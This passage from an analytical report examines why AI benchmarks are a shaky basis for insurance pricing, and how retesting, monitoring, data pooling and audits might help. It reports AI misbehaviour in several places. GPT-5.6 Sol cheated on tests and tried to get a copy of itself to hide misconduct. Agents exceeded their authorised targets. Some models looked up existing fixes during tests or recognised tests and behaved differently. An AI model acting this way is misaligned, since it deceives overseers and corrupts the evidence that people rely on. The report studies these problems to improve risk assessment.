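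If an insurer had promised in July 2025 to take 20% off the premium of any customer whose model could solve half of Tier 4, nobody would have qualified. By September 2026, every customer with the best model would have. If those customers were the 1,000 retailers from the first example, each paying $22,000, the insurer would have given up $4.4 million a year without any evidence that claims had fallen. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models reach the top of the scale. A discount table based on one benchmark may last only a few renewals.

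High scores should in principle interest insurers more than middling ones, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, but a test needs a great many questions to detect that difference. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so Astra's score means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones. A model with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 13% could plausibly get that result. Under the crude rule, the premium could therefore be several times too high or too low.

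### Questions with the wrong answers

Models sometimes fail benchmark problems because the problems are flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, each with a set of automatic checks that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem and removing the bad ones. It later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, despite the earlier review. In one, the checks require a function name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

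Those 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect agent would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. An agent with that score that had failed all the flawed problems would have failed only about 3% of the sound ones, but the insurer would have priced its coverage for a 19% failure rate, which is six times too high. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it is not a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test "Flawed".

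OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

Errors in SWE-bench Pro can also make an agent look safer than it is, which would make its premium too low. The best models' scores on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the latest score came from broken ones. Some of those tasks have automatic checks so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

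Epoch AI found a similar problem in FrontierMath. In May 2026 it posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 problems corrected and seven removed in Tier 4 alone. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original test. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain all of it.

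### Answers the model has seen

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which can include a public benchmark's questions and answers, a problem testers call contamination. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's published release notes.

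An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from finding the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, the score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. The failure rate rose from 12.9% to 27%, so the insurer's expected loss should have been about $209,000 instead of $100,000.

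The 63% figure overstates the problem. It corresponds to about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points when it could no longer look things up, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Looking up a published fix is also sensible for a working programmer. An insurer needs to know whether the customer's own code has published fixes, and private business software usually does not. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of tasks from public projects but only 14.9% of those from private commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%.

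Contamination costs insurers more as models improve. GPT-5 scored eight points lower on private tasks than on public ones, which raised its failure rate from 77% to 85%. If premiums are proportional to failure rates, that would add only 11% to the premium. For a model that scored 95% on public tasks, the same eight-point drop would raise the failure rate from 5% to 13%, and the correct premium would be more than two and a half times as high.

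### The software around the model

A model takes a test through other software, called a harness, which passes it the questions, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the foundation's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit in its memory.

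ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best score with the standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize publishes results from both the standard harness and the developer's own. It says a common harness allows a fair comparison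 between models, while the developer's harness shows what each model can do with its usual tools.

An insurer could badly misprice risk by comparing scores from different harnesses. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story made this mistake. Under the crude rule, with both runs at maximum effort, Astra's premium would be 27 times higher with the standard harness than with the Provider Adapter.

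That calculation also wrongly treats the score as a success rate. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes every game but takes more actions than the baseline gets less than 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and the other 52% can't be read as a failure rate. A deployer also usually runs a model in its own software, which may preserve more or less of the model's work than either harness, so neither score describes the system that the policy covers.

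### How testers count

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

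The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts. The last column shows the premium an insurer would charge at an invented rate of $1,000 per hour of time horizon.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $11,300 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $71,000 |
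| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over $270,000 |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. An insurer might care more about the cheating than about the time horizon, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a test may also break them in a customer's business. Counting cheating as failure gives an agent that cheats more a shorter time horizon and, in this example, a lower premium.

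METR also revises its methods. It assumes that the chance of success falls with the length of the task along this curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which is small next to the other uncertainties in the same analysis (METR, 2026). The choice of tasks alone often shifts an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. METR suspects that Opus happens to be good at a few of the public tasks. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

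The task lengths are doubtful too. According to METR (2026), testers timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Insurers also need to know what agents can do at success rates well above 50%, since few businesses would use an agent that fails half the time. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and, judging from METR's figures, roughly 70 minutes at 80%. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives a time horizon of about 20 seconds. METR then changed the data so that Opus passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved Opus's record, its 50% time horizon fell to nine hours, because the best-fitting curve is steeper without failures on easy tasks. The 80% time horizon rose to just over two hours,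 and the 99% figure would rise to about four minutes. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore change the estimate more than tenfold at the reliability that matters for insurance.

### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many were presented as measures of broad qualities such as reasoning or safety without clearly defining them, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. An underwriter should therefore check what questions a "reliability" test contains before relying on a high score.

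Risk & Insurance quotes Gallagher Re's verdict that benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss". The people who build the tests often agree. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons wrote in January that many people overstate the horizons' precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not support (METR, 2026). The same note explains that a time horizon describes the amount of human labour in a task, not how long an AI can work independently, and that the AI may finish the task much faster than a human would.

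Pricing on an irrelevant test can do more harm than having no test. In the example of 1,000 retailers, each has an average expected loss of $12,000. An insurer might charge the half with better benchmark scores 20% less ($9,600) and the other half 20% more ($14,400). If the scores have nothing to do with claims, the overcharged half can find a better price elsewhere. The 500 who stay will pay $4.8 million for cover that costs $6 million in claims. The insurer's own pricing causes this adverse selection, which it could have avoided by charging everyone the same.

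### Models that recognise a test

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Such a model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

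Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always stays within its authority during those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, and a premium based on it will be a tenth of what it should be. Running more tests will only make the insurer more confident in the wrong number. If the agent recognises every test, even 3,000 clean results would not show how it behaves in use. Every customer with the same model would also have the same hidden problem.

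Test recognition probably matters much less for ordinary mistakes. A chatbot that invents a refund policy by mistake is likely to do so in a test too. Test recognition is a bigger worry when a model breaks a rule to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has since built a test, based on that attack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The improvement may well be real, but METR had warned two months earlier that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less visibly, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct reassuring partly because OpenAI had caught it. An underwriter should want some evidence from real use as well before giving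 a large discount for a 0% result.

### An eightfold change during one policy

Even a perfect test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months, which would make it eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Growth may have been even faster, since METR's January note reports a roughly sixfold increase in nine months, a rate that would give elevenfold in a year. METR (2026) has warned that its enlarged set of tasks is nearly saturated, so it may become harder to tell whether the trend is continuing.

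If expected losses grew in proportion, the average over the year would be about 3.4 times the level on the first day. An insurer that set its premium from a test that day would collect less than a third of what it needed for claims. This assumes the customer always switches to the newest model. A policy tied to one model version would avoid much of the problem, although the customer might not want to stay on an old model for a year.

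However, we have no good reason to expect risk to grow in exact proportion. A better model fails less often at the same work, and the total loss depends on how much more work the customer gives it. Suppose that, on METR's curve, the time horizon rises from 12 hours to 96, β stays at 0.6, and the damage from a failure is proportional to the length of the task. At the start of the year, the customer gives the agent one-hour tasks, and it fails 18% of them.

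| What the customer does with the better model | Failure rate at year end | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it the same one-hour tasks | 6% | Falls by two-thirds |
| Gives it eight times as many one-hour tasks | 6% | Rises 2.6-fold |
| Gives it eight-hour tasks, but the same total hours of work | 18% | None |
| Replaces each one-hour task with an eight-hour task | 18% | Rises eightfold |

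An insurer that charged by the hour of human work replaced would collect enough in all four cases and too much in the first two. This supports Trout and colleagues' proposal to price by usage instead of revenue. The illustration may still understate the damage, because a customer that trusts an agent with an eight-hour task may also give it wider permissions and check its work less often, so that one failure costs more than eight times as much as a failure on a one-hour task.

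Trout and colleagues think severity is rising. They accept that models have become more accurate, but argue that capability has improved faster than reliability, and they cite the shift in claims from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. Those cases are weak evidence for a link between severity and task length. A chatbot can give a vulnerable person terrible advice without being able to do a day's work alone, and growth in users would increase the number of serious cases even if the models had not changed.

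For claims against developers, losses could also jump instead of growing steadily as AI improves. An AI that can't quite break into a company's network causes no loss there, but a slightly better one might cause a large loss. Epoch AI's June newsletter describes Anthropic's Mythos as a big jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though perhaps not in the ability to find them. It also shows reports of serious flaws rising sharply around the time Anthropic gave the model to selected partners. But reported flaws can be fixed, so the number of reports doesn't show whether insured losses rose or fell.

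### Keeping one scale while the tests change

Insurers could deal with saturation by using a scale that outlasts any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, a method developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" the benchmarks together. (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had financial support from Google DeepMind, whose models are among those that the index ranks.) In a simplified form, the method assumes that:

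expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and a model scores 90% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Under the formula, the model's ability is 2.2 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 point below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3.2 points harder. If a later model scores 73% on the new benchmark, its ability is 1 point above that benchmark's difficulty, or 2 points above the first model's ability. Its expected score on the old benchmark would be about 98.5%, where the two models would be hard to tell apart. Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks this way, as long as enough models take both the old and the new ones.

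A common scale would appeal to insurers mainly because it would keep old claims data useful. An insurer that knew how often systems built on models of different abilities had led to claims in 2026 could use that pattern to make a first estimate for a more capable model in 2028. It would still need the claims data, because an index value "on its own, is an abstract number", as Epoch AI puts it. General ability may also turn out to be only weakly related to the claims rate.

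A few faulty questions in one benchmark will have little effect on an average of 41 benchmarks. Averaging helps less with contamination and harness settings, because they can raise or lower a model's scores on many tests at once. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that they all put the models in the same order. Benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed slightly less than those from different categories. The samples are small, but this suggests that most benchmarks measure much the same general ability, and that an underwriter would learn less from a long list of scores than its length implies.

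### When the ranking is enough

Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. A change that moves every score by a similar amount would not matter to an insurer that knows its total expected claims from another source and uses the ranking only to divide the cost between safer and riskier customers. But most AI insurers have so few claims that they have to work out the total from the test, and for that they need accurate scores, not just an accurate ranking.

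Rankings can also change between test sets. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by less than half a point on public code, but Opus led by three points on private code. The gap on public code was too small to justify charging two customers different prices. Comparing results from different harnesses is a bigger danger. The press did this with ARC-AGI-3, and the comparison got the order right but greatly exaggerated the gap.

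### What property insurers did when their models changed

Property insurers have coped with large revisions to loss estimates before. They use computer models from specialist firms to estimate hurricane losses, and in 2011 RMS, one of the largest of those firms, released a new version of its American hurricane model. Estimated losses rose steeply for many insurers, especially on property some way inland. Insurers complained, compared the results with those of rival models and adjusted their prices and reinsurance over the following renewals, but they continued to sell hurricane cover.

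By that standard, METR's 20% correction should not trouble an AI insurer much. Even the twofold uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks might be tolerable in a policy with a low limit and enough capital behind it. A measurement that could be either 11 hours or more than 270 is much harder to use, but an insurer could ask for cheating to be reported separately from capability and price each on its own.

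RMS changed its estimate of a hazard that had itself changed little, and insurers could check the new figures against decades of storms and claims. But when a developer releases a new AI model, the hazard and the test may both change within the same policy year. If a correction then doubles the estimated failure rate, an AI insurer has hardly any claims data to check whether the old price was too low or the new one is too high.

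## Retesting, monitoring and independent access during a policy

An insurer can keep a price current just by comparing a customer's system this quarter with how it was last quarter, which doesn't require a benchmark that lasts for years. It is harder for the insurer to find out that the system has changed and to have the right to act on that before the policy ends.

### Keeping the price current

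Trout and colleagues propose a full audit when a policy begins, performance evaluations or red teaming about every quarter, and another full audit each year. Whoever writes the standard would revise it just as often, so that testers use the latest attacks. If a customer fails, the insurer helps it fix the fault and tests again. A customer that leaves the fault in place pays more or loses its cover at renewal.

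Quarterly tests can miss a real change in an agent's failure rate or show a change that hasn't happened. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of tasks, and evaluators give it 3,000 tasks each quarter. They should see about three failures, or nine if the failure rate triples. An insurer that raises the price at seven or more failures would catch a tripling about 79% of the time, but a 50% rise only about 17% of the time. If it retested 1,000 unchanged customers three times a year, it would also raise the price about 100 times by chance. If evaluators update the attacks each quarter, failures may also rise only because the test got harder. Evaluators can check for this by running some of the old tests alongside the new ones.

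An insurer can also require a customer that changes its model to report the old and new versions, the date of the switch and whether it can switch back. The insurer then decides whether to retest or restrict what the agent may do. This works only if the customer knows about the change. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A business whose product used the updated model might not have known there was a change to report, and a quarterly test would have had about a one in 13 chance of falling in that week.

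Another option is to sell three-month policies. The insurer would collect a new application and test result each time, and could change the price or decline to renew. However, assessing and selling a small policy costs a lot relative to its premium. The retailer in the first example paid $5,000 a year towards expenses. If a three-month policy cost as much to arrange as an annual one, the retailer would pay $20,000 a year. It could also lose its cover after one bad test, even if a contract with a business partner required it to stay insured.

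An insurer could keep the annual policy but change the price mid-term after a retest. Many American states restrict mid-term increases on ordinary commercial policies, so the insurer and customer would probably need to agree on a formula at the start. Workers' compensation insurers already charge a deposit based on expected payroll, then audit the actual payroll and collect or refund the difference. An AI insurer could do the same with usage. Test results would be a worse basis for the formula, because a customer that expects a higher price has a reason to delay the test or tune its agent to pass.

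Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data directly from cloud companies and model developers. The data could include the number of requests, the model version, how often the developer's filters block a request, and how often the agent moves money or changes records. An insurer could use this to charge by use, detect a new model version without waiting for notice, and see whether a customer-support agent had started giving financial advice. Because the data come from real use, they would also partly address Gallagher Re's complaint about benchmarks.

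Usage data won't show whether the agent's answers were right. Trout and colleagues note that a failing agent can appear to be working normally while producing plausible but wrong output. One developer's data also leaves out any work the customer sends to a rival's model or runs on its own computers. And developers may be reluctant to hand over records that could show their own model caused a loss.

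Monitoring can also give an insurer more reasons to refuse a claim. The law firm Browne Jacobson suggests in an article on Mondaq that insurers may come to treat monitoring as a minimum requirement, and offer customers without it worse terms or no cover. The firm warns that gaps in the logs, poor responses to alerts and known faults could lead to disputes over whether the policy pays.

### One retailer's year

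In this example, which uses invented figures, an insurer retests a retailer's customer-service agent every quarter. The retailer's expected loss is $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month. The developer replaces the model behind the agent twice during the year. The second model gets more refunds wrong than the first, and the third makes fewer mistakes than either. The policy gives the retailer a month to fix a fault before the price goes up.

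| Date | What happens | Expected loss per month | Amount charged for it per month | Who bears the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The first model passes its test | $1,000 | $1,000 | No difference |
| 15 February | The second model replaces it | $3,000 | $1,000 | The insurer, $3,000 by 1 April |
| 1 April | A retest finds the fault | $3,000 | $1,000 | The insurer, $2,000 by 1 May |
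| 1 May | The retailer makes staff approve refunds | $1,000 | $1,000 | No difference |
| 1 July | The agent passes a retest | $1,000 | $1,000 | No difference |
| 15 August | The third model replaces the second | $500 | $1,000 | The retailer, $750 by 1 October |
| 1 October | A retest finds fewer failures and the insurer cuts the price | $500 | $500 | No difference |

The insurer can expect to end the year $4,250 short. If it had never retested, and the retailer had used the second model unfixed until August, the expected shortfall would have been $9,750. Retesting cuts the expected claims from $21,750 to $14,750 because the retailer fixes the fault sooner. The three retests therefore save money only if each costs less than about $2,300, and in a year without a bad model they might save nothing.

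Testing on the day of each switch would work better, leaving the insurer only $2,000 short with two retests instead of three. For a small customer, the insurer might sensibly run a full retest whenever the model changes and cheap automated checks in between to catch unreported changes.

These figures are averages, and an actual claim could be much larger. If the second model causes a $500,000 claim in March, the insurer normally has to pay it, up to the limit, even though it priced the policy for the first model. But if the policy required notice of the switch and the retailer forgot, the insurer may refuse to pay, leaving the retailer to bear the whole loss. The retailer therefore has more to lose from missing a notice than from a mid-term price change.

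### Pooling incidents and claims

Testing can show how often a system fails, but insurers need claims data to learn what the failures cost. An insurer that covers 1,000 retailers might see 20 large claims a year, or 10 during the six months that a model stays in use. With 10 claims, its estimate of the claims rate would typically be off by about a third through chance. Ten such insurers that pooled their records would have 100 claims and a typical error of about a tenth. Pooling could therefore produce useful data on a model before its developer replaces it.

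Trout and colleagues want a shared database that records the model and version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the cause if known, and any logs. It would also include near misses and public reports, because many lawsuits settle privately or take years to resolve.

Insurers have often refused to share data that they thought gave them an advantage in a new market. The McCarran-Ferguson Act allows American insurers to pool claims data without breaching antitrust law. Trout and colleagues argue that hoarding AI data makes little sense because it goes out of date so quickly. But if a record is useful for only six months, an insurer still has a good reason to withhold it for those six months, and after that it no longer helps other insurers.

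Companies that use AI have even less reason to publicise a near miss, and insurers' lawyers may discourage them from keeping a record of it, as some did in cyber insurance. Aviation has partly solved this problem with a voluntary reporting system, run by NASA, that protects the people who report. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to build a similar database for AI. CSIS says this is the cheapest of its four proposals and that the other three depend on it.

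Trout and colleagues support a voluntary database too, but they doubt developers will report near misses that could hurt their reputations. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Insurers would also need access to the reports. The EU AI Act has rules on reporting serious incidents, but much of that data will go only to regulators.

### Incidents and usage from 2023 to 2025

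Because there was no pooled record, Trout and colleagues used public data to estimate whether frontier AI is becoming more reliable per use, as road-safety researchers do with deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic, such as the number of accounts it banned. Their usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on frontier models. It gives business spending double weight.

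Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. If claims followed the same pattern, a flat annual premium would soon be too low, and a fixed rate per use would soon be too high.

AIUC, which sells AI insurance, produced the analysis but is open about its weaknesses. There are only three annual data points, and some series have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harm with allegations and with misuse that developers blocked, while the usage index mostly reflects use by consumers rather than businesses. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the trend look better than it is. Greater efforts by developers to detect misuse, however, would make it look worse.

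The decline is still large if any one series is removed, with the 2025 ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. But it is smaller in the only comparison that uses one company's figures for both incidents and usage. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate fell by about an eighth. Trout and colleagues think better detection may explain why it did not fall further.

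The index does not measure severity either. If the average incident became five times as expensive over the two years, the expected loss per use did not fall. Insurers could use pooled claims to check whether severity rose.

### Who does the testing

Joerg Proeve argues in Insurance Thought Leadership that test results are no longer independent when the evaluator is also the insurer, which he says is the case with Armilla and AIUC. Trout and colleagues see an advantage in combining the two roles, because an insurer that tests badly has to pay the claims, while an ordinary testing firm earns its fee even if the system it approved later causes a disaster.

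Each argument applies to a different use of the results. An insurer that tests a system for its own pricing wants an accurate answer. It has less reason to be candid when the result is also a certificate that helps it sell policies and the customer sell its product. The evaluator's incentives also depend on whether it bears the losses. According to Proeve, Beazley provides the insurance behind AIUC's policies, so AIUC could earn money from certificates and sales while Beazley pays for most of the losses from mistaken evaluations, unless the two companies have agreed to share them.

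Customers have reason to fear a thorough test even if they trust the tester. Proeve says policyholders resist giving insurers internal data because the insurer might use it against them in a claim dispute. He also learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer may face a negligence claim if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it. He sums up the result as "better not to know," and thinks the problem is worse for AI because the weaknesses are harder to define and there is no patch to install.

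Cyber insurers can avoid some of this by scanning a customer's systems from the outside, but Proeve doubts scanning will work for AI agents. Testing a public chatbot from the outside might show how well it resists malicious instructions, but not what the agent is authorized to do or who has to approve its decisions.

The insurer could reduce both fears by promising in the contract not to use test results to refuse a claim unless the customer lied or ignored a written warning. The contract could also state that the customer remains responsible for fixing its own system. Trout and colleagues also propose that insurers charge meaningfully less when a customer gives evaluators deeper access. Such terms would not stop an injured outsider from demanding the test results in a lawsuit, so some customers would still prefer not to have any results.

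Proeve's remedy is an independent body between insurer and customer, like a credit rating agency between lender and borrower. But before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later defaulted. Insurers would be safer paying for the evaluations jointly, although each would then have to share the results with its rivals.

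### Models that outsiders cannot freely test

For some models, the developer controls who can run tests. Gallagher Re gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to vetted partners.

However, Mythos did receive some independent testing. Pocock cites an evaluation of its cyber capabilities by the British government's AI Security Institute, dated 13 April 2026. Insurers could therefore learn something about what the model could do, but they had no obvious way to choose the tests, repeat them after an update, or find out how often the model would make an expensive mistake in a customer's business.

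Restricted access also reduces the number of customers for whom an insurer needs that information, because a retailer without access to Mythos, for example, cannot have an accident with it. Insurers that cover Anthropic or its partners need the information most directly. A partner could test its own system and give its insurer the results, if its agreement with Anthropic allowed that. Insurers of other businesses may still have to pay claims if criminals obtain a model with similar abilities, but they could not learn from a test of Mythos how often criminals will attack.

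### California's audit laws and the developers' pledges

CIO Dive reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI assessment in September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies may pay the organisations that assess them reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An assessor may still go easy on a company to keep its business.

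SB 813 does not require any company to undergo an audit. The assessors must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on what they found in any particular AI system. Their first reports are due no sooner than a year after designation, so if the agency takes until its deadline, none will appear before 2029.

Insurers may benefit more from how the law treats audits in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A customer with a good audit may therefore be easier to defend, which would lower the expected cost of a claim even if the insurer learned nothing from the audit about how often the system fails.

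The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct "covered" AI audits from 1 January 2029. They may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An evaluator that also sells the company its insurance could well have such an interest. But SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the rule would probably not apply to a test done only to price insurance.

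AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, so an insurer would normally have to ask its customer for a copy. A cautious underwriter should also ask for any earlier audits, in case the customer kept hiring auditors until one gave a good result.

The developers' own pledges could give evaluators access much sooner. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator working inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack might have seen how the company's agents behaved during internal tests.

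These pledges are voluntary, and embedded evaluators will probably have to keep much of what they learn confidential. An insurer would need the developer's permission to see their findings, and has the best chance of getting it before selling the policy. Developers want far more cover than they can buy, so an underwriter can reasonably refuse to quote until it has seen at least a summary.

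## What an agreed risk threshold adds to a policy

Suppose an underwriter trusts a developer's evaluations and estimates from them that the developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss this year. The expected loss is $1 million. With better safeguards, the chance would be 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss $100,000. An insurer can price either risk. If a regulator then decided that any chance of such a loss above 1 in 5,000 was unacceptable, it would forbid the model without the better safeguards and allow it with them, but neither price would change.

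The two premiums might also be nearly the same. If an insurer set aside the whole $1 billion and its investors wanted an 8% annual return, it would need $80 million a year to pay them in either case. Before expenses and profit, it would charge $81 million for the riskier version and $80.1 million for the safer one. The gap would be proportionally wider for an insurer that could pool this risk with many unrelated ones.

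A premium also leaves out much of the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent, because the insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It prevents $4.5 million of expected damage a year, but an insurer with a $50 million limit saves only $45,000 a year in expected claims. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving as a discount, the developer would have little reason to pay for the safeguard. It might still do so if it expected to pay damages above the limit itself, but that incentive doesn't extend to harm that exceeds its assets or for which no court would hold it liable. A rule that forbade the higher risk could make the developer reduce it even when the discount is too small to justify the expense.

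### The thresholds that exist

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns a model's ability to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones.

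OpenAI's levels are meant to prevent "severe harm", which the framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar threshold is more than 600 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI had reportedly secured by October 2025. An economic loss could therefore exhaust the cover and still be far too small to count as severe.

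California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a much lower threshold of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses similar figures. But the framework's highest tier for cyber capabilities repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived its capability levels from a maximum acceptable harm, lowering that maximum more than a hundredfold should probably have changed them.

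The EU code leaves developers to set their own criteria for accepting risk. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, then adds a safety margin. However, it does not publish the maximum probability of harm it would accept, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

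| Threshold | Harm or ability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
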